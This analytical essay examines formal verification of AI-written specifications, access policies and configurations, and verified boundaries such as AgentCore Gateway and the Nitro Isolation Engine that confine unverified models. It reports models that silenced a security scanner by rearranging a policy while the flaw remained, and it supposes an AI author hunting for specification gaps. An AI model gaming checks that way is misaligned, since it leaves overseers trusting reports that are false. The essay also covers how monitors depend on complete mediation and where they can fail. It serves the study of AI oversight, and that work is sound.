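Ports are the closest match to AWS's project, and AI can already do some of them. De Moura describes an experiment in which Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with little human guidance. The result passed the original library's tests. Claude also proved that for any data *d* smaller than a gigabyte, and any compression level *l*,

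decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*.

This theorem is useful, but it would also hold for two functions that leave the data unchanged. The evidence that the program does what zlib does comes partly from the tests, so zlib is still the standard.

A standard helps only where people use it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another AI agent tested the new library with 105 million inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. But a 156-byte file whose header listed several exabytes of contents crashed the program by using up its memory, because nobody had written any theorems about the part that reads archive headers. The ordinary unzip program checks the listed size first, so comparing the two programs on that file would have exposed the problem. The agent also found a bug in Lean's own runtime, on which every compiled Lean program depends.

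Published standards vary in how well they serve as formal specifications. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels suit formal specification, and that web browsers and word processors do not. Its main example is PDF, which has a well-maintained standard and many implementations. PDF readers try to open broken files, because users blame the reader when a file won't open, and each reader repairs the damage slightly differently. Galois spent several years writing a formal specification of PDF, but the result matched neither what existing readers do nor any agreed view of what they should do. For most files in a large collection, nobody could say whether they were good or bad.

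Galois probably overstates the problem when it concludes that no precise and coherent specification can exist for most systems. Somebody with enough authority could specify what every PDF reader must do with a broken file, though many old files might then stop opening. But nobody can make that decision for PDF and have the developers of PDF readers follow it.

AWS did have this authority over Cedar, which it designed from scratch. Cedar's specification is a readable model in Lean, about a tenth the size of the production code. *How We Built Cedar* reports that writing the model and proving properties of it exposed four bugs in the design of the policy checker. The detailed model did not satisfy the team's simple statement of what the checker should guarantee. Proofs can therefore find mistakes in a specification when people have stated the same intention in two ways that conflict. Nobody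 had written down a second statement about milliseconds for the old authorization engine.

### When the program is its own standard

AWS was right to derive the specification from existing code because it had decided to keep the old engine's behavior. This would be a bad way to check a new program written by an AI model, since a specification derived from faulty code may include the fault.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this happens. They collected 1,403 short C programs that people wrote for programming contests, 903 of which were wrong. They gave three language models each program and the text of its problem, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. A faithful specification should make the verifier reject a wrong program.

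Each model produced a specification classed as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. This figure probably understates what the models can do, because many of the other specifications were malformed or too complicated to classify. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and newer models are now available. More worryingly, the verifier accepted the wrong program in 185 of 2,709 attempts (7%). In 111 of those, the specification appeared to have repeated the program's mistake, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose the mistake.

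A shop that asks an AI model for a refund function, a specification and a proof could get three things that agree with one another and are all wrong. The shop can reduce this risk by having the specification written from the refund rule before any code exists, as AWS does when it applies existing specifications to changes by coding agents. Somebody still has to check the specification against the rule.

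The shop might try to create a standard for the refund desk as a whole by running the AI model beside its human staff for some months and comparing their decisions, much as AWS did with its two engines. This would be a useful test, but a disagreement would be harder to interpret, because the staff member might be wrong, or two staff members might have decided the same complaint differently. The comparison also couldn't lead to a proof, because nobody can write down a person's sense of fairness the way AWS could write down the behavior of its old engine, which was a program.

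### Are partial specifications enough?

People who want more formal verification often reply that nobody needs a complete specification. Lahiri (2026) makes this case well in *Intent Formalization*, which accepts that only the user can say whether a specification is right and proposes asking about the points where a misunderstanding is most likely.

If someone asks a model to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, or 1, 3, 4 if the user wanted every repeated number gone. A tool can find an example like this, where candidate programs give different answers, and show it to the user. In a study with 15 professional developers, such a tool raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. Lahiri also cites work in which conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects.

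AWS's record supports this reply. The rule about denials is a partial specification, because it doesn't define which statements match which requests. It is still worth proving, because customers who write deny statements rely on it. A cap on refunds and a guarantee that a program never reads memory it shouldn't are also partial specifications worth proving.

A partial specification can easily look complete. Lahiri gives the example of a function that should return the elements two lists have in common. A language model wrote a specification that required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed the specification by also requiring every common element to appear in the result. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the same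 fault in a specification for sorting, which required the output to be in order but did not require it to contain the original items.

This limits what partial specifications can do for AI systems. Each rule that forbids something adds some protection, but a system can obey them all and still be useless, like the refund function that refuses everyone. To require that the function also treat honest customers well, the shop would have to define who is honest and what they deserve. Partial specifications therefore work well for AWS's limits on agents and for most code that AI writes, but they don't make it possible to prove that a system's overall effect is good. An AI author that deliberately looked for gaps in the specification would make this problem worse.

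### How well people spot a wrong specification

Most arguments for AI-written proofs assume that people can at least check the specification, which is usually shorter than the code. The experiments so far are discouraging. Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, to check rules for an agent in a simple game of capture the flag. The rules were written in a temporal logic, which describes events over time, and participants had to decide whether the rules would keep the agent safe and let it finish its task. They were right 45% of the time on average, and tended to approve rules whether or not the rules were valid.

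Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar pattern with ordinary code. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a condition that a language model had written to describe the function's output. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct conditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would get by guessing, and they were equally confident about both. One typical incorrect condition, for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold, skipped pairs of equal numbers. Explanations in English did not help overall, and poor ones made the programmers more confident.

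These results also cast doubt on studies that ask people for their opinion of a specification. In *SpecSyn* (2026), for example, reviewers rated machine-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. That is mildly encouraging, but reviewers who often miss errors might rate a flawed specification highly.

AI models do better on some tests. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing formal specifications for 581 programming problems. It ran each specification on test cases, including inputs that human competitors had designed to break one another's programs. The best model wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and the other frontier models did so for 51% to 58%. The models often failed on problems for which they could write a correct program. When a language model judged the specifications instead, it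 missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

Amster and colleagues improved on this kind of judge by splitting the work between two models. One translates the specification into English without seeing the original request, and the other compares the translation with the request. The separation matters because a reader who has just seen "sort a list" expects the specification to describe sorting, much as the human reviewers were inclined to approve what they saw. In a test on Dafny contracts, the method caught 94.5% of the faulty ones, all of which had passed Dafny's verifier, and accepted 91.7% of the faithful ones.

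These rates come from short textbook programs and contest problems. Researchers could measure faithfulness only because these tasks have clear requirements and known answers, so the results are weak evidence about tasks without them. For those tasks, a better measure would be how often independent reviewers given the same request agree that a specification is faithful, and how often they notice deliberately planted errors. If reviewers can't agree on what the refund desk owes customers, the shop needs to decide on a rule before anyone can formalize it.

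AWS could run a version of this experiment on its own history by giving experienced reviewers the authorization specification as it stood before shadow testing, along with the documentation but not the old engine, and counting how many of the seven mistakes they find. The 13 earlier differences would provide more cases. If the reviewers found nearly all the mistakes, careful reading might be enough for new software that has no existing system to compare it with. If they found only a few, the specification was accurate mainly because AWS had an old engine to copy, and people who ask AI for something new should expect similar mistakes to remain.

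## Using solvers to check access policies and configurations written by AI

Access policies are among the easiest specifications for a computer to analyse, because each one describes a yes-or-no decision about a request with a few known parts. AWS has run solvers on its customers' policies for years, and now also runs them on policies that AI models write. The solvers are very good at finding faults in a policy and differences between two policies, but they can't determine whether a policy is the one the customer wanted.

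### From a policy to a formula

*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) gives the example of a musician who keeps files on S3 and wants the public to read only the songs and lyrics from one album. One statement in the musician's policy allows everyone to read every file. The other denies everyone access to every file except those whose names match "mp3s/A1/\*.mp3" or "lyrics/A1/\*.txt". It takes some thought to see which files even this short policy leaves open.

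AWS's tool Zelkova would check it in three steps:

1. Zelkova turns each statement into a condition on a request *x*. The condition covers who is asking, what they want to do, which file they want and the circumstances, such as the network they are using. Patterns with stars become conditions on text.
2. It combines the conditions. A request gets access if some allow statement *A* matches it and no deny statement *D* does:

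   allowed(*x*) = (*A*₁(*x*) or *A*₂(*x*) or …) and not (*D*₁(*x*) or *D*₂(*x*) or …)

3. It adds the question as a further condition and passes everything to SMT solvers. Here the question is whether the policy allows any request for a file outside the album, so the solvers look for an *x* that the policy allows although the file's name matches neither pattern.

No such request exists for any possible file name, because the deny statement matches every file outside the two patterns. If the musician had typed "mp3s/A\*/\*.mp3" by mistake, a solver would instead return a request for a file such as "mp3s/A2/song.mp3". Anyone can confirm such an answer by running the request through the policy. When a solver finds no such request, people have to trust the solver or check a proof that it produces.

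Zelkova gives each query to several solvers at once and uses whichever answer comes first, usually within seconds. If they all run out of time, S3's control against public access treats the policy as public. This protects the data but can lock customers out of it. Within five years, Zelkova grew from about a thousand solver calls a day to a billion.

AWS reached this scale partly because it stopped asking customers for specifications, which most of them would never write. Its Access Analyzer service uses Zelkova to find who outside a customer's account can reach the customer's data, and the customer decides whether each finding is intended. Customers still have to know what they want, but judging a finding such as "this company can read that folder" is much easier than writing a formula.

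### Comparing an old policy with a new one

AWS designed Cedar, its newer policy language, to allow this kind of analysis. A Cedar policy consists of "permit" and "forbid" rules, which combine like allow and deny statements. A separate schema lists the kinds of users, actions and data that the rules may refer to. Cedar has no loops, and its decisions don't depend on earlier requests, so a program called a symbolic compiler can translate the rules into a formula for an SMT solver.

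AWS gives the example of a shop that changes its rule on bulk discounts. The old policy allows a discount on orders of at least 50 items unless the order includes a limited-edition product. The new policy makes the exception apply only if the order also has more than 200 items. At first sight an extra condition might seem to make the policy stricter. Let *q* be the number of items, and let *L* be true if the order includes a limited-edition product:

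old(*q*, *L*) = *q* ≥ 50 and not *L*

new(*q*, *L*) = *q* ≥ 50 and not (*L* and *q* > 200)

To find out whether the new policy allows anything that the old one denied, the solver looks for values that make this formula true:

new(*q*, *L*) and not old(*q*, *L*)

The new policy requires *q* to be at least 50, so the old policy can deny an order that the new one allows only if *L* is true. When *L* is true, the new policy also requires *q* to be at most 200. Every limited-edition order of 50 to 200 items is therefore a solution, and AWS's example is an order of 73 units. The solver also checks the reverse, old(*q*, *L*) and not new(*q*, *L*), which has no solution because the old policy requires *L* to be false, and the new policy then allows the order too. AWS's tool therefore labels the new policy "more permissive".

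The result doesn't show whether the change was a mistake, since the shop may have wanted small limited-edition orders to get the discount. But a manager who can't read formulas can still say whether an order of 73 limited-edition items should qualify.

### How AgentCore writes a policy from a sentence

AgentCore Policy, the AWS service that limits which tools an agent may use, lets an administrator describe a rule in English and has a language model write the Cedar. Suppose an administrator writes, "Gold and platinum customers may have refunds of up to $1,000." The service then works as follows:

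1. The model drafts a Cedar rule.
2. The service builds a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools, and Cedar's validator rejects the draft if it mentions a tool or a parameter that doesn't exist.
3. A solver checks whether the rule allows everything, denies everything or contains a condition that nothing can meet.
4. If a check fails, the model uses the result to correct its draft.

When the administrator attaches the rules to a gateway, the service analyses the whole set. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule passes the solver's check by itself, but together they prevent gold customers from ever getting a refund. The service refuses to attach a set with such a fault and explains why.

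The checks would treat different drafts of the $1,000 rule differently:

| The model's draft permits a refund if | What the checks find |
|---|---|
| the tool's "refundTotal" is at most $1,000, but the tool has no such parameter | The schema check rejects it |
| the customer is both gold and platinum | The rule can never allow a refund |
| the amount is at most $1,000 or more than $1,000 | The rule allows every refund |
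| the customer is gold and the amount is at most $1,000 | Nothing |
| the customer is gold or platinum and the amount is at most $10,000 | Nothing |

The last two drafts are wrong but internally consistent. The repair step can also produce such a draft. If the model has required a customer to be both gold and platinum, it can fix the contradiction and pass the check by changing "and" to "or", as the administrator wanted, or by deleting "gold".

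A solver could catch the incorrect $10,000 limit if somebody gave it a second formula stating the right limit, but then the administrator would already have had to write the rule correctly in logic. AWS says the checks significantly improve the accuracy of the policies, which is plausible, but it gives no figures.

### How often AI-written policies are wrong

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tested access policies written by AI for 200 requirements in English, each with a known correct policy. A solver compared each AI-written policy with the correct one on every possible request. When OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna wrote the policies directly, 132 of the 200 (66%) were equivalent to the correct ones.

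The researchers then tried the same model with a system that builds checks for each requirement before the model writes the policy. The checks are "floors", which are requests that the policy must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what it may allow. A person or a second model approves the small pieces that the system uses to build the checks. The first model then writes a policy, and a solver returns an example whenever the policy breaks a floor or a ceiling. This raised the number of correct policies to 178 (89%).

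The system completed 197 policies, and all of them passed their checks, but 19 were wrong. In all 19 cases the checks were wrong too, and in 17 they required the policy to grant access that the correct policy denies. According to the study, AgentCore looks for general faults, such as conflicts, but doesn't check the policy against each requirement. It would therefore probably let through more wrong policies than the study's checks did, though the researchers didn't test it.

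Some errors are made in the schema, before any rules are written. In one of the study's examples, band members may download any track from their new album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", a member of any band can download the album. No later check can find this mistake, because every check uses the schema's vocabulary.

The 200 requirements were clearer than most real ones, because a language model wrote them from structured descriptions. The researchers also took 316 requests from the requirements of three other systems, for course registration, conference management and medical records. For these systems, the models had to write the schema as well. Policies from direct generation decided 109 of the requests correctly, compared with 268 for policies from the system with checks. A request counted as a failure if the schema could not express it.

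An earlier experiment suggests that a model's fluent explanation of a policy is weak evidence that the model understands it. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers had models explain 587 AWS policies in English and then, in a fresh session, rebuild each policy from the explanation. The best model, Grok 3, produced an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time, while models without extended reasoning did so 15% to 46% of the time. When the reasoning models predicted whether a policy would allow particular requests, they were right only 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models would presumably do better.

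The study concludes that there is a paradox in having AI write policies. An administrator who gives a complete specification doesn't need the AI, because ordinary software can translate it. If the specification is ambiguous, there is no correct answer to compare the AI's policy with. This conclusion oversimplifies a little, because most requirements fall somewhere in between, and people can fill the gaps when somebody points them out. The later system points out gaps with questions such as whether a list of permitted cases is complete.

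AI-written policies can also be too strict. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a model translate 88 rules for a medical-records agent into Cedar. Cedar's tools checked the policies for contradictions, and another language model judged whether they kept the rules' meaning. The researchers then replayed recorded runs of agents doing ordinary medical tasks. The agent tried to change a patient's record in 259 of these runs, and the policies blocked 253 of them.

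This may have been correct, because two of the rules required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation first, which the recorded agents apparently had not done. But the study measured how much the policies covered and did not test whether agents could still do their work, so its results don't show whether the policies enforced the rules well or were too strict. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off policies that are too narrow.

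### Whole cloud configurations

Besides access policies, AI now writes the text files in which engineers describe cloud servers, storage and networks. These files are often written for Terraform, a tool that builds what they describe. Studies mostly check them with scanners, which look for known bad patterns such as unencrypted storage and so give much weaker assurance than a solver's proof.

In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) ran the same three scanners on 1,196 AI-written configurations and 634 human-written ones. Small files tend to have more findings per resource, so Shaw compared files of similar size. Configurations from each of the 12 model versions had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human-written ones. The gap was widest for the simplest files and was not statistically significant for files with 20 or more resources.

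These figures overstate how often the models made insecure choices unprompted, because 52 of the 100 tasks asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open port. Without those tasks, the models still had about 2.4 to 4.2 times as many findings as the human files, depending on how researchers classified the tasks. The human files also came from public collections, which may be tidier than what most companies use.

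Scanners differ widely in what they classify as secure. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven models on 17 AWS tasks. When given detailed security instructions, Claude Opus 4 had a pass rate of 92.5% on one scanner and 23.1% on another. An error rate from such a study therefore depends heavily on the scanner's rules.

Models can also remove a scanner's warning without fixing the flaw. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) asked three older models to repair flaws in Terraform files. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, removed the warning in 83.3% of its 96 repairs. For 14 of its repairs to real-world files, the researchers could compare Terraform's plans from before and after the repair. The flaw remained in 10 of them, though this is a small sample. In some, the model had rearranged an access policy so that the scanner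 no longer detected a rule granting access to every resource, although the policy still granted it.

Zelkova would do better here because its answer depends on what the policy allows rather than its wording. An engineer could use it to check whether the repaired policy still allows the action on any resource outside a stated list, but would have to know to run that check and supply the list.

### Checking a chatbot's answers

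AWS's Automated Reasoning checks apply the same division of labour to a chatbot's answers. Let *M* be the rules from a company's written policy, *P* the facts that an answer relies on and *C* its conclusion. If several models translate the answer in the same way, a solver gives one of these main verdicts:

- Valid, if *M* and *P* together imply *C*.
- Invalid, if they imply that *C* is false.
- Satisfiable, if *C* could be true or false.

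The service returns the verdict but doesn't block the answer, so the company's own software has to decide what to do with it.

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) describe the service, which they helped build at AWS, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, uses the example of a park that charges $50, with a lower price in the low season, a discount for seniors and credits that visitors can buy cheaply. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly says no. The visit costs $35.75 without credits, but the solver finds that buying 15 credits for $9 lowers the total to $35.34. Two of Anthropic's models had accepted the chatbot's answer.

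This is an impressive catch, but it depends on how one reads the policy's 10% tax on "the final expense". The solver applies the tax to the $32.13 that the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.13, the total would be $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. The solver does the arithmetic correctly under either reading, but it can't determine which reading is correct.

### What the 99% figure measures

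AWS advertises "up to 99%" accuracy for these checks. The 2025 paper reports that the service "exceeds 99% soundness", and the later version defines soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. AWS's test used 563 answers to questions about written policies, about two-thirds of them correct, and checked each answer three times. With the strictest setting, the results were:

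| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Decisions that were not wrong approvals | 1,679 of 1,689 (99.4%) |
| Precision | Approved answers that were correct | 169 of 179 (94.4%) |
| Recall | Correct answers that the service approved | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) |
| Accuracy | Decisions that were right | 717 of 1,689 (42%) |

A service that never approved anything would score 100% for soundness. The paper acknowledges that soundness rewards abstaining and should be read together with recall. It argues that companies in regulated industries care most about how often the service approves a wrong answer, and that the chatbot can rewrite an unapproved answer or pass it to a person. This argument is reasonable, but few customers would guess that a service with "99% accuracy" could approve only one correct answer in seven.

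AWS has also described the figure wrongly. Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), in *Prove It, Part 2*, say that the service was correct in over 99% of the cases where it marked an answer as valid on this benchmark. That share is the service's precision, which the paper reports as 94.4%.

Precision depends on how often the chatbot is right. If the service made mistakes at the same rates as in the test, about 99.4% of approved answers would be correct for a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, and about 89% for one that is right half the time. The claim could therefore be true for a good chatbot, but the published test doesn't show it.

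For comparison, three language models that judged each answer without using formal logic had a precision of 92.4% when all three had to agree, and approved 32.4% of the correct answers. AWS's service wrongly approved 10 answers, compared with their 30, but it also approved fewer than half as many correct answers. Without the repeated translations, it did slightly worse than the three judges on both precision and recall. Its clearest advantage is that it returns the rules and the translation behind each verdict, so a person can find the mistake.

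All of these results used rules that no person had checked. In a small test on an airline's refund policy, a person spent several hours correcting the rules. Wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers that the service approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. This is encouraging, but with only 20 approvals after the corrections, the result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. Some corrections needed a decision from the airline. For example, its policy offered a refund for a delay of at least five hours but didn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim it.

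Buliani and colleagues estimate that checking 100,000 short answers a month would cost $13.60, compared with $80,000 for human reviewers. But a person or another system still has to handle the answers that the service doesn't approve, which were 89% of the total in the benchmark. On policies from six businesses, letting a chatbot rewrite its answers three times raised the share approved from 9% to 46%. Repeated attempts also give wrong answers more chances to be approved, so AWS would need people to check the rewritten answers to show that the increase is a real improvement.

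### Checking the translation itself

A solver can help check a translation of text into a formula only if it has something to compare the translation with. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) warns against relying on the solver's verdict alone. If a model writes "less than" where the text has "greater than", the correct and incorrect formulas may both have solutions, in which case the solver gives the same verdict for both.

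*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, proposes translating a formula back into English, formalizing that English again and having a solver compare the two formulas. The paper tests this on parts of Texas law. If the formulas differ, at least one translation is wrong. If they agree, the first translation may still be wrong, because the English version can repeat its mistake.

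*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) offers a more independent comparison, using a hand-built grammar of English to derive the possible logical readings of a sentence. A solver then checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. "Every student read a book", for example, can mean that they all read the same book or that each read a book, not necessarily the same one. The system accepts either reading, and gives no verdict when it can't analyse the sentence fully. The verdicts it did give were almost always right, on benchmarks of mostly simple sentences. Legal and company policies are much harder to parse. The system also can't determine which of two legitimate readings the writer meant, which may be the main question for a rule about refunds.

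Ambiguity also makes translation accuracy hard to measure. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which compares formulas from several models, reports up to 100% accuracy on its strictest test sets. But the researchers had removed 48% of the benchmark data after finding ambiguous and inconsistent examples, and companies can't discard their ambiguous rules as easily.

### What would settle how far to trust these checks

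In the most useful test of AgentCore, real administrators would each write a rule in English and then, before seeing any Cedar, decide which of a few dozen requests should be allowed, including awkward ones chosen by someone else. AgentCore would write the policies, and researchers would count those that pass every check but wrongly allow or deny a request. They could repeat the test without the solver to see how much it contributes. A second administrator should judge the same requests. If the two disagree, the rule is unclear, and researchers shouldn't count the result against the model.

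For the chatbot checks, AWS could have experts examine answers that the service approved in real use. If 300 independent approvals contained no mistakes, precision would very likely be above 99%. The published test had only 179 approvals, some of them for repeats of the same question. AWS should also report how many correct answers the service failed to approve, and separate the results for companies that had checked their rules from the results for those that had not.

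AWS may already know how often customers change or withdraw AI-written policies, and publishing this would help. But such records would mostly reveal policies that are too strict, because people notice when an agent can't do its job. They may never notice that it has a permission it shouldn't have, so any test needs to include requests the policy should refuse.

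## How a verified boundary around an unverified model works

A policy restrains an AI agent only if another program enforces it on the agent's actions. That program is a verified boundary if people have proved properties of it and the agent can act only through it. The argument for such boundaries is a short theorem with several premises. AWS has satisfied more of those premises for virtual machines than for AI agents.

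### The theorem

If every action of a model passes through a boundary, and the boundary permits only actions that preserve a property *P*, then *P* holds whatever the model does.

At the refund desk, *P* could be that total refunds on an order never exceed its limit *L*. Let *r*ₖ be the total after the agent has made *k* requests. When the agent asks to refund an amount *a*, the boundary permits it only if 0 ≤ *a* ≤ *L* − *r*ₖ. The proof is an induction over the requests:

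1. Before the first request the total is zero, so *P* holds.
2. Suppose *P* holds after *k* requests, and the agent makes another. If the boundary refuses, the total stays the same and *P* still holds. If it permits the refund, then *a* ≤ *L* − *r*ₖ, so the new total *r*ₖ + *a* is at most *L*.
3. *P* therefore holds after any number of requests.

The proof doesn't depend on why the agent asked for a refund, so it holds whether the model is confused, hijacked or brilliant. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) expresses this in Dafny by declaring the model as a method with no body. Dafny can assume nothing about what such a method returns except its type, so it must prove the property for every action the model could choose.

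The induction needs six premises:

- The system starts in a state where *P* holds.
- Every action that could affect *P* passes through the boundary. This is complete mediation.
- The check is sound, which means that it permits an action only if *P* will still hold afterwards.
- A permitted action has the effect that the boundary expects. A refund of 4,000 cents must raise the total by exactly 4,000.
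- The model can't alter the boundary, its rules or the records it relies on, such as the refunded total.
- Nothing else changes those records between the check and the action. Two refunds that the shop approves at the same moment, each on the basis of the same old total, break this premise.

Security engineers have used this design, called a "reference monitor", for decades. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), which credits the idea to Anderson (1972), applies it to agents. The monitor intercepts each tool call, works out the state that would result, and then allows or blocks the call. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves much the same theorem by induction. It explicitly assumes complete mediation, meaning that every action is checked, and that actions have no side effects outside its formal model.

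The theorem can cover only some properties. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) cites a result from 2000 that monitors of this kind enforce safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A boundary can stop an excessive refund, but it can't make the agent pay an honest customer. Moon and Varshney also point out that a proof about the boundary guarantees very little if one permitted action is to run any command on a computer.

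### How AWS confines its customers' programs

The Nitro Isolation Engine is AWS's best precedent for this theorem because it has to work no matter what customers run. AWS rents out virtual machines, many of which may share one physical server. A customer can run anything inside their virtual machine, including software designed to break into the others.

A program called a hypervisor manages the virtual machines on each server. AWS's Nitro Hypervisor has kept them isolated from one another since 2017, but it also contains device drivers and business logic, which made it hard to verify, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. AWS therefore moved the code that enforces isolation into the Nitro Isolation Engine, a much smaller program beneath the hypervisor. AWS wrote the engine in a restricted form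 of the language Rust, leaving out features that would have complicated the proofs.

The engine is what the computer scientist John Rushby named a "separation kernel" in 1981. It enforces isolation but leaves the hypervisor to decide which virtual machines to create, how much memory each gets and when each runs. The hypervisor no longer has the privileges to carry out those decisions alone, and must send the engine a request, called a hypercall, for any operation that touches a customer's data. If a bug made the hypervisor request that one customer's memory be given to another, the engine should reject the request.

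Hardware helps with complete mediation. When a program in a virtual machine uses a memory address, the processor looks up the real location in a set of translation tables. The engine controls the tables that confine each virtual machine (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*), so a customer's program can't reach another customer's memory just by guessing its address. The engine doesn't have to inspect each access, because the processor applies the tables every time.

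### What AWS proved about the engine

Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists four sets of properties. AWS proved them in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

Functional correctness means that each verified hypercall meets its contract, a precondition and a postcondition like those in s2n-bignum. For example, if a running virtual processor mistakenly makes a hypercall to switch itself on, the contract requires the engine to return the error "AlreadyOn" and change nothing else. The proofs also show that each call finishes.

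The same proofs also establish memory safety and the absence of runtime errors, which means the engine never stops because of a faulty instruction.

AWS proved confidentiality and integrity separately. Integrity means that an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private data of the others unchanged. Confidentiality is harder to define, because a program can leak a secret without copying it. In an example from Amazon Science, two machines each have a public and a private register. Both public registers contain 0, but one private register contains 0 and the other contains 1. An observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private one contains 1. The public registers now differ, so the observer can work out what each private register contains.

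AWS's proof rules this out by comparing pairs of states. If two states look the same to an observer before an operation, they must look the same afterwards, except for information the system is designed to reveal. This is the same induction as for refunds, with "the two states look the same" in place of *P*.

### How far those proofs reach

Mulligan reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025. By 2026 there were about 330,000, according to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the verification. This is comparable in size to the proofs for the operating-system kernel seL4. The line count is a better guide to effort than to how much was verified, because many of the lines describe the processor, the Rust code and the specifications. Amazon's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that when the proof was about 250,000 lines long, an ordinary laptop could check it in half an hour.

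The proofs don't yet cover everything the engine does, although Mulligan's announcement says that it "behaves as specified for all operations". Chong and colleagues report that the proofs covered the main hypercalls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls and part of the handling of aborts, which occur when an instruction or a memory access fails. The proofs did not yet cover the management of PCI devices, such as network cards, or the virtual interrupt controller, which signals to a virtual machine that something needs its attention.

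These gaps matter because the induction works only if every operation preserves isolation. If one unverified operation could expose a customer's memory, proofs about the others wouldn't prevent it. Saidi claims only that isolation holds "for any sequence of events covered by the verification". AWS relies on review and testing for the rest, as most software companies do for all their code.

The proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs of the seL4 kernel assume that some assembly code is correct, that the kernel has started up properly and that attached devices don't overwrite its memory. The seL4 confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing leaks. AWS deals with a similar risk by design. Customers' virtual machines never share the processor's fastest caches, according to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing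 side-channels*.

Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Until it does, outsiders have to rely more on AWS's account than they do with its cryptographic library s2n-bignum, whose proofs are public.

The proofs already apply to any AI agent that a customer runs in a virtual machine on one of these servers, just as they apply to any other program. The verified boundary protects the data of other customers on the server from the agent, but it does not limit the refunds the agent can pay with its own customer's money.

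### A refund request through AgentCore Gateway

AWS's boundary for refunds and other tool calls is AgentCore Gateway. It sits between an agent and its tools, which communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting the two. Suppose a shop attaches a set of rules written in AWS's policy language Cedar, and a customer then asks its agent for a $450 refund. The request goes through these steps:

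1. The agent's software asks the gateway which tools it may use. The gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would deny in all circumstances. The refund tool is on the list if the rules could allow at least one refund.
2. The model writes a call to the refund tool, with the order number, the amount of $450 and the reason "Defective product".
3. The gateway receives the call along with an access token that identifies the user. The model can choose the amount, but it can't change the identity recorded in the token.
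4. Cedar evaluates the rules. It denies the call unless a "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does.
5. If Cedar allows the call, the gateway passes it to the refund tool. Otherwise the agent receives an error message saying that policy enforcement did not allow the call.

The example rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a refund only if the user is named John and the amount is less than $500. AWS's stated requirement is "$500 or less", so the rule wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless here, but it shows how easily a rule can differ from its description.

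AWS says hiding tools removes a whole class of risk, because a model can't call a tool it doesn't know exists. This claim is slightly too strong, since an attacker's message could give the model a hidden tool's name. Cedar would still deny the call at step 4, so the protection doesn't depend on keeping the name secret.

### What is proved, tested and configured

The proofs about Cedar apply to a model of it written in Lean, and AWS tests the production version against that model. AWS describes no comparable proof for the gateway's code, which has to intercept each call, pass Cedar the right facts and enforce its decision.

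Much of the rest depends on whether the shop attaches the rules to the gateway and chooses the right mode.

In "LOG_ONLY" mode, which AWS intends for testing, the gateway records Cedar's decisions but doesn't enforce them. A shop that forgot to switch to "ENFORCE" would have no boundary. The shop must also ensure that the agent can't reach its tools without going through the gateway. The rules apply only to tools. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* states that the gateway always allows requests for stored prompts and for resources such as files, the other two kinds of content in MCP.

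The shop also has to choose a rule that preserves the property it cares about. If it wants to refund no more than $500 on each order, a rule that limits each call to less than $500 isn't enough, because two $450 refunds on the same order add up to $900. Cedar can't add them up, since its decisions don't depend on earlier requests.

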